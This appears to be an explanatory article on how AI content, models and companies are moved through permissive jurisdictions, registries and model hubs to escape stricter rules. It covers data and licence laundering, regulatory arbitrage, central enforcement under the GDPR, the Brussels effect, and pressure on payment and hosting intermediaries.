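# Moving AI content, models and services through permissive countries and platforms to escape stricter rules

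## What it means to launder AI output through a permissive venue

Laws on artificial intelligence differ between countries, and so do the terms of websites that host AI models and AI-made pictures, music and books. People and companies who find one set of rules too strict can often choose another. Venue shopping means registering a work, hosting a model or placing a company under a particular country, regulator, registry or platform because its rules or enforcement are looser. Some critics call it laundering when the work, model or company then returns to the stricter place with a status it could not have gained there. Much of the argument over the practice is about whether that word fits.

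Laundering AI output through a permissive venue takes three steps. First, a piece of content, a model or a service leaves a strict venue or bypasses it. Second, it gains a status in a loose venue, such as a copyright registration, a licence, oversight by a lenient regulator or hosting by a willing provider. Third, it enters or re-enters the strict venue, where people treat that status as if it settled the matter. Someone who moves abroad and sells only to customers there is venue shopping but not laundering, because the third step is missing.

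In a hypothetical case of content laundering, a designer makes a poster by typing one sentence into an image generator. Her country's copyright office refuses to register pictures with so little human work, but an office abroad accepts her application without asking how she made the picture and sends her a certificate. She sends the certificate to an online marketplace at home and asks it to remove a competitor's copy. In most countries, such a certificate records a claim and does not create a right.

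A model hub is a website, such as Hugging Face or Civitai, where people upload, find and download AI models. Many of these models have open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model's parameters and run it on their own machine. A model variant is a downloaded model that someone has trained further for a purpose, often by making a small add-on file, called a LoRA, that adjusts the original. Suppose a hub bans variants that imitate living actors. An uploader copies his variant to a hub with no such ban and gives it a licence that allows any use. An app developer who could not have found the file on the first hub finds it on the second, relies on the licence, and builds the variant into a product for the same public that the first hub serves.

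A company can similarly choose its regulator. For example, a company that sells a romantic-partner chatbot across the European Union could open its main office in the country whose data-protection authority has the fewest staff. Under the EU's one-stop shop rule, that authority would then lead oversight of the company's cross-border data processing.

Aryan Sharma, a law student, writes in Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) that companies "exploit permissive jurisdictions and simultaneously access restrictive ones via intermediaries". Sharma gives no example, and examples are harder to classify than Sharma implies.

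### Where the word comes from

Andy Baio, an American writer and programmer who runs the blog Waxy, brought the word "laundering" into AI debates with an essay on "data laundering" in September 2022, when image and video generators had just reached the public. He found that university groups or non-profits had often gathered the data behind these generators. They collected pictures and clips from the web for research, and companies then used the datasets, or models that researchers had trained on them, in commercial products. Baio wrote that the arrangement "allows corporations to avoid accountability and potential legal liability", in a passage quoted by Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2022). He granted that nobody yet knew whether training on copyrighted material infringes copyright, but argued that a rights holder has a harder case to make when the collecting and training took place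 in a non-commercial setting.

This version uses the research world as the permissive venue, so nothing has to cross a border. Research has its own legal exceptions and tolerance for scraping, and the material takes on the status of "made for research".

Later datasets partly match Baio's description. The curators of CommonPool, a large collection of links to captioned web images, say it is meant for academic research and do not condone training deployed models on it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that they nevertheless released the table of links under a licence that permits commercial use. CommonPool's family of datasets had reached 2.2 million downloads on Hugging Face, half a million of them in October 2024. Commercial use seems likely, since some people who posted on the dataset's GitHub page mentioned downloading it for a company, but it is unclear whether any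 popular commercial model trained on it because developers often do not disclose their training data.

A German court has since ruled on the best-known dataset of this kind. LAION, a non-profit association, published a collection of image-text pairs for training AI, and the photographer Robert Kneschke sued it for copying one of his pictures. On 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed his claim on two grounds, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*. LAION could rely on the copyright exception for text and data mining (automated analysis of large bodies of material) in scientific research, even though companies could also use the dataset. According to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright*, the commercial users did not matter because they had no decisive influence on LAION. The legal force of Baio's complaint would therefore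 depend on whether a company controlled the non-profit or merely downloaded its work.

The court's other ground also weakens the laundering story. German law has a general exception for text and data mining, which companies can use too, and rights holders can opt out of it in machine-readable form. The site that showed Kneschke's photograph forbade automated access in ordinary prose, which the court found software in 2021 could not have understood. On this reasoning, LAION did not need its research status, and a company could have copied the same picture for the same purpose under the general exception. Going through a non-profit therefore helps only where the opt-out works. The ruling covers making the dataset but does not decide whether generative models may be trained on it, and the case is now before the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. CEPIC's *German Federal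 Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reports that a hearing was scheduled for 3 September 2026, and Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the decision.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) also applies the word to licences, defining licence laundering as the stripping or replacement of legal rights and obligations as an asset moves along a supply chain. The researchers compared the licence labels at each stage of 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model on Hugging Face to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no declared licence, though items further down often declared one. Among the chains with a declared licence at every stage, permissive licences reached the application 95.1% of the time. Each category that imposes obligations,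 such as a ban on commercial use or a duty to share on the same terms, did so less than 7% of the time. The licence for StarCoder, a model that writes code, prohibits certain uses, but 314 of the 321 applications that build on it and declare a licence declare one outside that category.

The 95.1% figure partly reflects habit, since a developer who labels everything permissive will preserve a permissive licence by accident. The sample is also narrow, because only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data and the chains come from the more popular of those. But *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found the same trend, with licences loosening from parent model to variant even where that might breach the parent's terms.

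None of this shows that anyone meant to hide anything. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that developers who face an obligation they cannot satisfy fall back on the permissive label they know, or use none. The word "laundering" comes from money laundering, which normally requires a launderer who knows or suspects that the money is dirty. Applying it to data and models assumes that they were tainted at the start and that someone chose the route to clean them. A university group that publishes a dataset for other researchers may have no such intent, and a company that later downloads it may do so only because it is free.

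A permissive licence does not necessarily protect the person who relies on it. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the MIT licence, which no author had granted. The Danish Rights Alliance, which forced its withdrawal in 2023, spoke of an "opportunity to launder copyright infringement". In the US case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

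### Evasion, avoidance and ordinary choice

Suppose a country requires a label on every AI-made video that a domestic company publishes. One studio there strips the labels and tells the regulator that actors made the films. This is unlawful evasion, because the studio breaks a rule that applies to it and conceals the breach. A second studio sets up a foreign subsidiary to publish the same unlabelled videos to the same viewers. This is lawful avoidance, because the rule covers only domestic publishers. A third studio moves abroad because rents are lower, or because it thinks the labelling law is foolish, and makes videos for people in its new country. Most people would call that an ordinary choice.

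A court can distinguish evasion from avoidance by asking whether the rule covers the facts. Avoidance is harder to distinguish from ordinary choice. Writers on finance and company law call avoidance regulatory arbitrage. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) describes it as targeting the gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its legal treatment. *The Economic, Legal and Social Dimension of Regulatory Arbitrage* (Friedrich and Thiemann, 2021) describes it as formal compliance with rules "while violating their very spirit". Both definitions fit the studio with the foreign subsidiary, where the videos and viewers stay the same and only the publisher's address changes. Neither definition helps much when people disagree about the spirit of a rule.

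The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, faced this problem in *Centros Ltd v Erhvervs* (1999), a company law dispute. A company formed in the United Kingdom, which had never traded there, wanted to register a branch in Denmark, where the law required far more starting capital. The judges held that choosing the member state with the least restrictive company law "cannot, in itself, constitute an abuse", according to the passage on Lexploria, a legal research database. Denmark could still act against fraud. The ruling is the strongest legal support for treating venue shopping as an ordinary choice, but it rests on a treaty freedom that EU members grant one another, which a model hub outside the EU cannot invoke.

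### Connecting factors

A rule applies to an activity only if a connecting factor, a fact that ties the activity to the rule, is present. Thomas Helbing's *Territorial Scope (Article 3 GDPR)* uses the term for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which relies mainly on two such factors. The regulation's *CHAPTER I General provisions* applies it to processing in the context of a firm's establishment in the Union, wherever the processing takes place. It also applies to firms with no establishment there if they offer goods or services, paid or free, to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there.

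Firms can avoid different rules in different ways, depending on what makes each rule apply. If a rule depends on where a firm is established, the firm can open its head office elsewhere without changing its product.

When the law that applies depends on where an act takes place, a company can carry out the act abroad. Copyright works largely this way, so the location of the servers that train a model matters. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's response to a British consultation on AI and copyright, which pointed to "companies making strategic decisions on where to train models". OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, so the remark is partly a warning to the legislator. Training abroad does not always avoid liability. When the German music-rights society GEMA sued Suno, an American maker of AI songs, the Munich court applied US law to the training in the United States and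 found that it infringed copyright. The court also found infringements in Germany, in the songs the model had memorised, its offer to the public and its output. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports the ruling and adds that the picture agency Getty's British case against Stability AI had partly failed because some of the acts took place abroad.

A destination rule applies where a product is used, so moving the supplier's office or servers does not exempt the supplier. The supplier can give up the market by geoblocking, which means refusing service to users who appear to be in a given country. It can also geoblock loosely, knowing that users can disguise their location, or ignore the rule and expect the regulator to struggle to enforce it abroad.

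A firm can also rewrite its contract terms, which can determine which company in its group a user deals with and which law governs the contract. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* cites Facebook, which changed its terms and conditions to reduce the exposure of its user data to European privacy law. Under the GDPR, such a change cannot remove protection from people in the EU if the firm offers them a service, but it can remove protection from people elsewhere whose only link to European law was a contract with a European subsidiary.

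### Counting what moves

When a venue tightens its rules, activity there usually falls. Some of it may turn up elsewhere, and two simple formulas keep track of how much:

Displacement rate = increase at other venues ÷ reduction at the venue that tightened

Net reduction = reduction at the venue that tightened − increase at other venues

Suppose a hub bans a class of model variants, and its weekly downloads of them fall by 1,000. Over the same period, weekly downloads of such variants at other hubs rise by 600. The displacement rate is 600 ÷ 1,000, or 0.6, and the net reduction is 400 downloads a week.

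Climate economists use the same ratio to measure carbon leakage, which the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) defines as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act to cut them, divided by the reduction inside those countries. Criminologists do the same calculation when a police operation pushes crime into the next district.

A rate of 1 means that all the lost activity moved elsewhere, so the total did not change. A rate above 1 means that the ban increased total activity. If downloads elsewhere had risen by 1,300, the rate would be 1.3 and the net reduction would be −300. That could happen if news of the ban drew attention to the variants, or if the new host made bulk downloading easier. The rate falls below zero when activity at other venues shrinks too, perhaps because uploaders lose interest or expect the same ban there. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining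 Displacement* calls this a diffusion of benefits and notes that many evaluations of crime prevention record it.

In each of these cases, the hub that issued the ban sees its downloads fall by 1,000, so it cannot tell from its own figures whether the ban worked or made matters worse. Counting downloads on other hubs helps, but the rate will still look lower than it is because nobody can count downloads in venues such as private chat groups.

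Background growth causes a subtler error. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* corrects for it with a comparison area that the measure did not touch. Suppose that after a ban, the hub's downloads fell from 3,000 to 2,000 while those at other hubs rose from 5,000 to 5,600. The raw displacement rate is 0.6, but it is unreliable without a check of the background trend. If downloads of a similar class of variants that no one banned grew by 10% everywhere, the hub would have reached about 3,300 without the ban and the others 5,500. The ban therefore removed 1,300 downloads and displaced only 100, a rate of about 0.08. If the comparison class had instead shrunk by 10%, the same counts would give a rate of about 1.6.

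The harm done by the displaced activity matters as well as its volume. Criminologists call displacement benign when the crime that moves does less harm than before, and malign when it does more. A drop from 1,000 downloads to 600 may not be an improvement if the remaining 600 have moved to a host that never removes anything.

### Where the views part

People who agree on all these definitions still disagree about what to do, because they answer three questions differently. The first is whether the strict venue recognises a status gained in the permissive one. If it ignores the foreign certificate or the borrowed licence label, the customer gained nothing useful from the permissive venue, and the remedy may be just to tell marketplaces and app developers so. The second is whether activity moves or shrinks when a venue tightens its rules. Those who want common rules with a central enforcer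 expect displacement rates near 1 whenever a single venue acts alone. Those who would rather act on market access expect the rate to drop once payment networks, app stores and hosting companies join in, because suppliers depend on them to reach users or money. The third is whether moving is wrong. Download counts can't answer this, because it depends on whether people who have lawfully arranged to be outside a country's rules still have any obligation to follow them. Defenders of venue choice say they don't.

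## The case for common rules and central enforcement

Supporters of common AI rules or a joint enforcement body argue that a company needs only one permissive country to escape all the strict ones, and that the permissive country may profit while people elsewhere bear the harm. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation* (2025), explain how this could happen by describing a game between governments and technology companies. They doubt that governments will respond by agreeing on common rules, so their work supports this account of the problem more than the proposed solution.

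### How the game runs

When a government decides that a technology harms its citizens, it normally passes a law that covers conduct on its own territory, because it has inspectors, police and courts there and pursuing companies abroad is expensive.

Companies can then comply, leave the market or evade the law. Lancieri and colleagues define evasion as moving the regulated activity to a country with looser rules while hoping to keep supplying customers in the first country. The word covers lawful avoidance as well as rule-breaking. How easily a company can evade the law depends on its product. A car maker that moves abroad must still bring its cars through ports, where officials can seize them, but a digital service arrives over the internet, and governments find websites hard to block. Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where its fair-use defence succeeded, and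 then showed snippets to readers in Europe. Scanning the books in Europe might have infringed copyright, but European copyright law did not reach scanning done elsewhere.

A government can tolerate evasion of its rules or extend its law to conduct abroad. As cartels became international, American and European competition authorities extended their laws to price-fixing that raises domestic prices, wherever the companies made the deal. The US Congress also extended its law in 2018, after an appeals court held that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe. The CLOUD Act requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it.

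The players can repeat these moves until they settle into one of four outcomes:

- The government does not regulate, because it sees little harm or because policing evasion would cost too much.
- Companies comply, because moving is expensive or because they expect the law to follow them.
- Some companies comply and others evade, and the government puts up with the products that break its rules.
- Companies withdraw from the market.

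### When moving pays

Suppose a chatbot company earns €10 million a year in a strict country, before counting the cost of that country's AI law. Complying would cost €4 million a year. Serving the same customers from a permissive country would cost an extra €1 million. If the company moves and the law reaches suppliers abroad, it risks a fine of €12 million a year, but the government may struggle to collect from a company with no staff or assets on its territory. Moving pays when:

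Cost of moving + (chance of paying the fine × fine) < cost of complying

| Situation | Cost of complying | Cost of moving, with expected fine | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law covers only companies in the country | €4m | €1m | Moves |
| Law covers all suppliers, 10% chance of paying the fine | €4m | €1m + €1.2m = €2.2m | Moves |
| Law covers all suppliers, 30% chance | €4m | €1m + €3.6m = €4.6m | Complies |
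| Law covers all suppliers, 30% chance, host country gives a €1m tax break | €4m | €0 + €3.6m = €3.6m | Moves |

The company complies once the chance of paying the fine exceeds 25%, or a third if it gets the tax break. If complying cost €11 million and the fine were certain, the company would lose money either way and leave the market.

The tax break comes from the second version of the game, in which companies share what they save with the host country. Lancieri and colleagues treat this as a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to govern it. Their example is Ireland, which presented itself as a low-tax, low-regulation base within the EU. Technology companies brought well-paid jobs and exports, which gave Ireland a reason to keep accommodating them while other EU countries bore the costs. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched the incentives.

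If both countries shared a law and enforced it equally, the chatbot company would pay €4 million to comply in either one, so even with the tax break it would save nothing by moving.

If many countries instead extend their own laws abroad, companies face overlapping and sometimes conflicting duties. They have to work out what each law requires and build separate versions of their products, and they lose some of the benefits of a single large network. Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible global outcomes. Countries may keep different local rules and live with some evasion, as they do in consumer protection. They may harmonise them, as competition authorities partly did. Companies may adopt one large market's strict rule everywhere, which scholars call the Brussels effect. Apple did this when it put USB-C sockets on iPhones worldwide after an EU mandate. Or the world may fragment, with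 companies leaving some countries, as Google and Meta left China.

The game's inventors expect AI rules to be fragmented, with occasional cooperation between allies, because governments increasingly treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security. The game sorts possibilities and does not measure how many companies move. Its inventors also think evasion is fairly rare, even among digital companies, partly because companies know that governments can pursue them. This is a reason not to assume displacement rates near 1. In the third row of the table, the company likewise complies without any common rule.

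### A Union authority for the largest data-protection cases

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, is a useful test of whether common rules are enough, because it applies in every member state. *GDPR 10 years on* (Hodge, 2026) still describes national differences in enforcement as a problem. Under the one-stop shop, the lead authority decides whether to investigate a company and drafts the decision. Other national authorities can object to the draft, and the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, settles only the points in dispute.

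Brito Bastos and Pałka (2023), in *Is Centralised General Data Protection Regulation Enforcement a Constitutional Necessity?*, think this works tolerably for a Hungarian pizzeria that sends unwanted advertising to customers in Austria. They argue it works badly for what they call cases of common European concern, such as the complaint against Meta over personalised advertising that the campaign group noyb brought for an Austrian and a Belgian user. The Irish authority first intended to accept Meta's legal argument, then proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million. The Board overruled it, and the final fine, about four years after the complaint, was €390 million.

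They propose that a Union authority handle such cases. The EU could create a new body, or give the powers to the Board or to the European Data Protection Supervisor, an existing EU watchdog. In choosing cases, the authority would weigh how many people are affected, how serious the threat is, how complex the law is and whether the company comes from outside the EU. By default it might take any case that reaches three-quarters of EU countries, or one with ten million or more users across at least six. It could also take smaller cases, such as a start-up with a dangerous facial-recognition tool that operates in only a few countries, and hand back others, such as a chess website that has users everywhere but may pose little risk. Ireland would still supervise an Irish university, but the Union authority would supervise Facebook.

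Under central enforcement, large foreign companies could no longer choose their supervisor by choosing where to open an office. It would also reduce the backlog that builds up when they all choose the same supervisor. In 2021, more than 97% of the major cases referred to the Irish data protection authority were unresolved. Its budget that year was €19.1 million, while Meta spent $9.8 billion on administrative and legal operations. Brito Bastos and Pałka also expect less favouritism towards local employers. They compare the problem to banking before the eurozone crisis, when national supervisors were too lenient with their own large banks.

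They go further and argue that EU law may require the change. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires independent authorities to control compliance with data-protection rules, so if only a central authority can do that effectively in the largest cases, the EU has a duty to create one. The argument depends on that condition. The Meta case and the backlog show that the present system is slow and lopsided, but not that a central body would be quicker.

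How far companies have captured the Irish regulator is also disputed. In a ProMarket summary of their work, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold write that technology companies captured it "to preclude GDPR enforcement". *Explaining one-stop-shop* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Ireland issues 66% of fines, evidently by value, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. But the high total is weak evidence that Ireland enforces the rules strictly, because it supervises many of the largest companies and, as the Meta case shows, other authorities sometimes push its fines up.

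Others would centralise enforcement of more than data protection law. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, count 171 EU digital laws and 315 bodies that enforce them. Enforcement is already partly centralised, because the European Commission directly enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms (Tech Policy Press, *The Enforcement Dilemmas in Europe's Digital Rulebook*).

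### Whether victims abroad lack a remedy

Pathak (2026), in *Private Law Challenges of AI-Generated Content in Cross-Border Digital Markets*, makes a similar argument about victims. In Pathak's example, someone in India uses an AI system trained in the United States to make a deepfake (a realistic fake of a real person) that defames a French citizen, and a Chinese platform hosts it. Pathak says that no country's law governs the liability.

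Pathak bases this on a comparison of the law in the EU, the United States, China and India. Differences between the four laws don't show that none of them applies. Courts have rules for deciding which country's law to use, and the victim's position depends on those rules.

*Deepfakes and Private International Law* (Treppoz, 2026) considers where a French deepfake victim could sue and what a court could order. If the defendant lives in the EU, she can sue in France for all the damage. Otherwise, French rules determine whether she can sue there, and Treppoz expects them to allow it because countries widely accept jurisdiction where harm occurs. The judge would probably apply French law, although no clear precedent covers online harm, and could order the deepfake's removal worldwide. The order would be strong if French or EU officials could enforce it, but might be weak if an American court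 had to recognize it.

Pathak's "none" is therefore an overstatement. The victim has a court that can hear the case and probably a law that applies, but may have no way to make the Indian user pay or the Chinese platform delete the file. A shared law on deepfakes would not solve this unless courts in different countries also enforced each other's judgments.

Pathak also says that complying with all four regimes at once is "mathematically impossible", but that would be true only if two countries demanded opposite things for the same user. Companies can often serve different versions in different countries, though this reduces their scale, as Lancieri and colleagues describe.

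Common rules look especially distant for deepfakes. Dinwoodie (2026) notes in *Deepfakes and Private International Law* that countries agreed quickly on digital copyright treaties in the 1990s because they already shared basic principles of copyright. They share no such principles on a person's image. Pathak also considers a global treaty utopian and proposes smaller steps, including a watermarking standard and liability for whoever has "demonstrable control" over the system.

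### Objections to common rules and a central enforcer

Critics say common rules will settle at the lowest level of strictness. If a treaty needs every country's consent, the least willing country decides how strict it is, and countries that profit from loose rules have good reason to hold out. Lancieri and colleagues think the greatest danger is that companies will write the common rule themselves. A weak rule may even reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist who adapts it, and finds that this can happen when the legal minimum for safety investment is low. The model has a single regulator and no borders, so it applies to treaties only by analogy.

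The GDPR is a partial answer. EU countries can pass data-protection law by qualified majority, so no single host country can veto it, and even critics of the GDPR's enforcement call its rules among the strictest in the world. But a majority can also loosen them. noyb's *AI* (2026) objects to a leaked proposal by Ireland, which holds the presidency of the Council of the EU, saying it would put AI companies' profits above people's rights. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that member states agreed in October on a position that would simplify the GDPR but keep its current definition of personal data. Countries could instead agree on minimum rules and leave each other free to set stricter ones. That would limit what a company gains by moving, and no country would have to weaken its law.

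Harmonisation is also slow. Competition authorities made some progress without a treaty by working through international networks. In Völkerrechtsblog, Sharma also suggests that countries recognise compliance with each other's rules. This could make laundering easier, because a company approved in a lenient country would be entitled to enter a strict one. Sharma would allow mutual recognition only where the requirements already match in substance, so much of the harmonising must come first.

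A central body could also make a mistake everywhere at once. Barczentewicz, in *A serious target for improving EU regulation*, criticises data-protection authorities for taking a "privacy-maximalist" view. If he is right, a central authority could impose that view on the whole EU, and no neighbouring country could show that a milder reading works. But under the one-stop shop, a single decision about one of the largest companies already applies across the EU, so centralising those cases would mainly change which authority makes the mistake. The objection is stronger against a worldwide body, because countries disagree about what AI rules are for and can learn from each other's errors.

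Companies can capture a central body too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that regulated firms often bend rules towards their interests without corruption. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that the risk grows where technology changes fast and companies know more than their regulators. Governments can also put pressure on a central body. Zenner and Koomen describe the Commission as caught between enforcing the rules and courting the governments whose companies it regulates. Brito Bastos and Pałka would exclude the Commission because they think it lacks independence.

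Defenders of centralisation can reply that under the one-stop shop a company also needs to win over only one regulator, which it can choose. But other authorities can object under that system, and their objections raised Meta's fine more than tenfold. A captured central authority might face no such check. Giving the powers to the Board would preserve some of that check, because every national authority has a seat there.

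## The case for acting on market access and on intermediaries

Laundering works only if the content, model or service gets back into the strict country. A government that controls this last step can act without the permissive country's agreement. It can adopt a destination rule and count on suppliers to comply because they want to keep their customers there. It can also press the intermediaries that suppliers depend on, such as payment networks and hosting companies, which often have offices and customers in the strict country even when the supplier has none.

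### Why suppliers accept a large market's rules

A supplier facing a destination rule, such as the EU AI Act's clause on systems whose output people use in the Union, can comply, leave the market, or stay and break the rule. If it leaves, it earns nothing there. If it complies, it earns its profit there minus the cost of complying. Compliance therefore beats leaving when:

Profit from the market > cost of complying there

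Profit here means what the supplier would earn before compliance costs, but after losing any customers who dislike the changed product. The chatbot company in the earlier example earns €10 million a year in the strict country and would pay €4 million to comply, so it stays. A start-up that earns €2 million there from a similar product would probably geoblock the country, because testing and documentation cost much the same however many customers a company has. For the same reason, a small country that copies a large country's rule would probably lose more suppliers than the large country does.

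Some suppliers sell exactly what the rule forbids. Complying would cost them nearly all their profit, so they will either leave or defy the rule.

Defiance can tempt other suppliers too, because a supplier that ignores the rule keeps its profit until someone stops it. Compliance beats defiance only when:

Expected fine + (chance of losing access × profit from the market) > cost of complying

If the chatbot company has no assets in the country and expects never to pay a fine, it will comply only if it sees more than a 40% chance of losing the €10 million market. A larger market makes exclusion more costly, but the country must also be able to enforce it. *Even Giants* (2022), a paper on how states shape international market rules, says more generally that "market size alone does not equal market power". A state also needs the capacity to write, monitor and enforce its rules.

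### When one market's rules spread worldwide

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" to describe companies following one large market's rules everywhere. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), she argued that the EU can spread its rules this way without international institutions or other countries' cooperation.

Bradford sets out five conditions in an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021). The market must be large, with capable regulators and politicians who want strict rules. The rules must target something that cannot easily move. Consumers rarely emigrate to escape a product standard, whereas investors can move their capital when financial rules tighten. It must also be impractical or unprofitable for the company to sell separate strict and loose versions of its product. Sometimes the law makes this impossible, as when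 one regulator's objection stops a global merger. In other cases the technology is hard to separate, or the company wants a single brand and fears telling some customers that it protects them less than Europeans.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, turn this last condition into a comparison of profits. By the time a company considers selling its compliant version abroad, it has already paid the fixed cost of developing it. Leaving aside differences in the cost of proving compliance, it sells that version everywhere when:

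Sales lost abroad + extra running costs abroad < cost of maintaining a second version

Suppose the chatbot company would lose €2 million in foreign sales and pay €1 million more in running costs if it used its compliant chatbot worldwide. If a separate version would cost €5 million a year to maintain, the company sells the compliant one everywhere. If it can switch off the age check for users abroad for €500,000, it sells two versions. The lost sales and running costs grow with the number of foreign customers, while the cost of a second version mostly does not. Companies therefore seldom apply a country's rules worldwide if it has a small share of world sales. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated in 2022 that the EU had at least 15% of the AI market.

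How far an AI rule spreads abroad also depends on how early in development it applies. A developer that follows a training-data rule in only one market may have to train a second model, which is expensive. A notice that the user is talking to a chatbot is easy to show in one country and hide in another. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected the AI Act's requirements for some high-risk products, such as medical devices, to spread, and its transparency duties to spread only weakly. They expected bans to have little effect abroad, because a company can drop the product in the EU and keep selling it elsewhere. Their best precedent is the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, which gives Europeans the right to delete their data and the right to take it elsewhere. They cite a count in which 58% of popular websites gave Americans both rights.

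The Brussels effect reduces laundering when it leads a company to offer the same version everywhere, because users in the strict country then have no looser version to bring in or to reach by disguising their location. It helps least against products that a country wants to keep out altogether, because bans are the rules least likely to spread.

Some critics object to the Brussels effect even when it works. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, calls market-access conditions coercive and objects that people affected abroad have no democratic say. Bradford replies that the EU does not need to coerce anyone, because companies adopt its rules out of self-interest. That answers the objection for companies but not for their customers in Colombia or Kenya, who get a product built to European rules. The objection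 has little force against a destination rule that companies apply only in the country that made it.

### Suppliers with nothing to lose

Britain's Online Safety Act shows what can happen when a country applies a destination rule to suppliers with no assets there. The Act requires websites, including foreign sites with British users, to protect users from illegal material and children from pornography. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a political blog's account of testimony that Melanie Dawes, chief executive of the regulator Ofcom, gave to a parliamentary committee in October. According to that account, companies had paid two of the eleven fines issued since March 2025, four of the offending sites had geoblocked the UK, and three were running unchanged.

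The message board 4chan refused to pay Ofcom's £520,000 fine. When Ofcom asked again, 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, sent an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*. Byrne's *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026) argues that Ofcom cannot enforce its fines in the United States. He cites an American court's remark that 4chan could "avail themselves of the protection of American courts" if Ofcom tried. He also quotes Dawes's admission that if foreign courts get in the way, at some point "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money".

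The court's remark was not binding, but Byrne is probably right about the money. However, collecting fines is a poor measure of the law's success, because a site that geoblocks the UK without paying has still stopped serving most British users, which is what the law was for. Fines can also change a site's conduct. Ofcom (2026) announced in September that a pornography site had introduced age checks as the regulator fined it £730,000. The law has failed with the three sites that have not changed.

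Ofcom can ask a court to order other companies to cut a site off from British income or British users. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's director for online safety, wrote to a House of Lords committee in October asking for this power to be strengthened. Ofcom cannot currently seek an order against a site solely for failing to pay a fine, or against one that has geoblocked the UK but could lift the block the next day. He also wants the law to state clearly that an order can expand to mirror sites without Ofcom going back to court.

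American politicians may make such action riskier for regulators. Byrne, quoted by Tsai, points to two bills before Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, that would let Americans sue foreign regulators over censorship orders. But an order to a British internet provider to block a site would still take effect in Britain, even if an American court ruled against the regulator.

### Why a few firms can close a market

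An intermediary has much more to lose than the suppliers it serves. A card network, for example, earns far more from a large country than from any one merchant, so it will obey that country's rules and drop a merchant that ignores them.

Acting on market access and intermediaries matters most where suppliers are hard to find. Nudify services, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, are an example. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, examined 181 such sites for *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026). One of the busiest has company registrations in England and Belize, chooses Estonian law in its terms, and has one company collect the money and another provide the service, so a regulator would struggle to decide whom to fine.

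The same sites depend on very few technical suppliers. Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and shields them from attack, serves about 58% of the sites, and the hosting company Vercel serves another 16%. Two issuers supply the security certificates for 88% of them. ISD found no sign that these companies know what role they play. Payments are concentrated too. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard announced they would block card payments on Pornhub (Associated Press, *Visa, Mastercard won't allow charges for services on Pornhub*, 2020).

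*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps eleven kinds of technology behind fake nudes, including search engines, advertising platforms and online communities. Four kinds of intermediary matter most here, and each misses some cases.

| Intermediary | What it can cut off | What it can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment network or processor | Card payments | The merchant's declared business, its sales and disputed charges | What a dishonest merchant really sells, and income from advertising or cryptocurrency |
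| App store | The app's listing and in-app purchases | The app and its description | The service's website, and what users buy with another app's currency |
| Model hub | Hosting and downloads | Model files, descriptions and download counts | What anyone does with a model after downloading it |
| Hosting or delivery company | The site's server, speed or protection | The domain and its traffic | The real owner, and whether people in the photos consented |

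Merchants exploit these gaps. Bellingcat's *How to Get Started* (2024), a guide to investigating online payments, warns that sellers may hide what they sell from the payment company. Its example is a nudify site that advertises itself as free and shows prices only after a user signs up. In 2022, Mastercard (2022) learned from a court ruling that advertising revenue "outside of our view" seemed to be funding Pornhub, and it told banks to stop accepting its cards at the advertising company too. Some nudify bots on the messaging app Telegram take payment in Telegram Stars, a currency that users buy through Apple or Google. Both companies ban nudify apps, but the purchase looks to them like any other payment to Telegram.

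Model hubs are a weaker point of control because nobody can recall a downloaded model, but they can make models harder to find. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, calls hubs "gatekeepers" and warned Hugging Face that Australians were using models it hosts to make child abuse material. Hugging Face then changed its terms to require all account holders to take steps against such misuse of the models they upload. Australia changed a worldwide rule, much as in the Brussels effect, without having an especially large market. Intermediaries can also press one another. The model hub Civitai tightened its rules after pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

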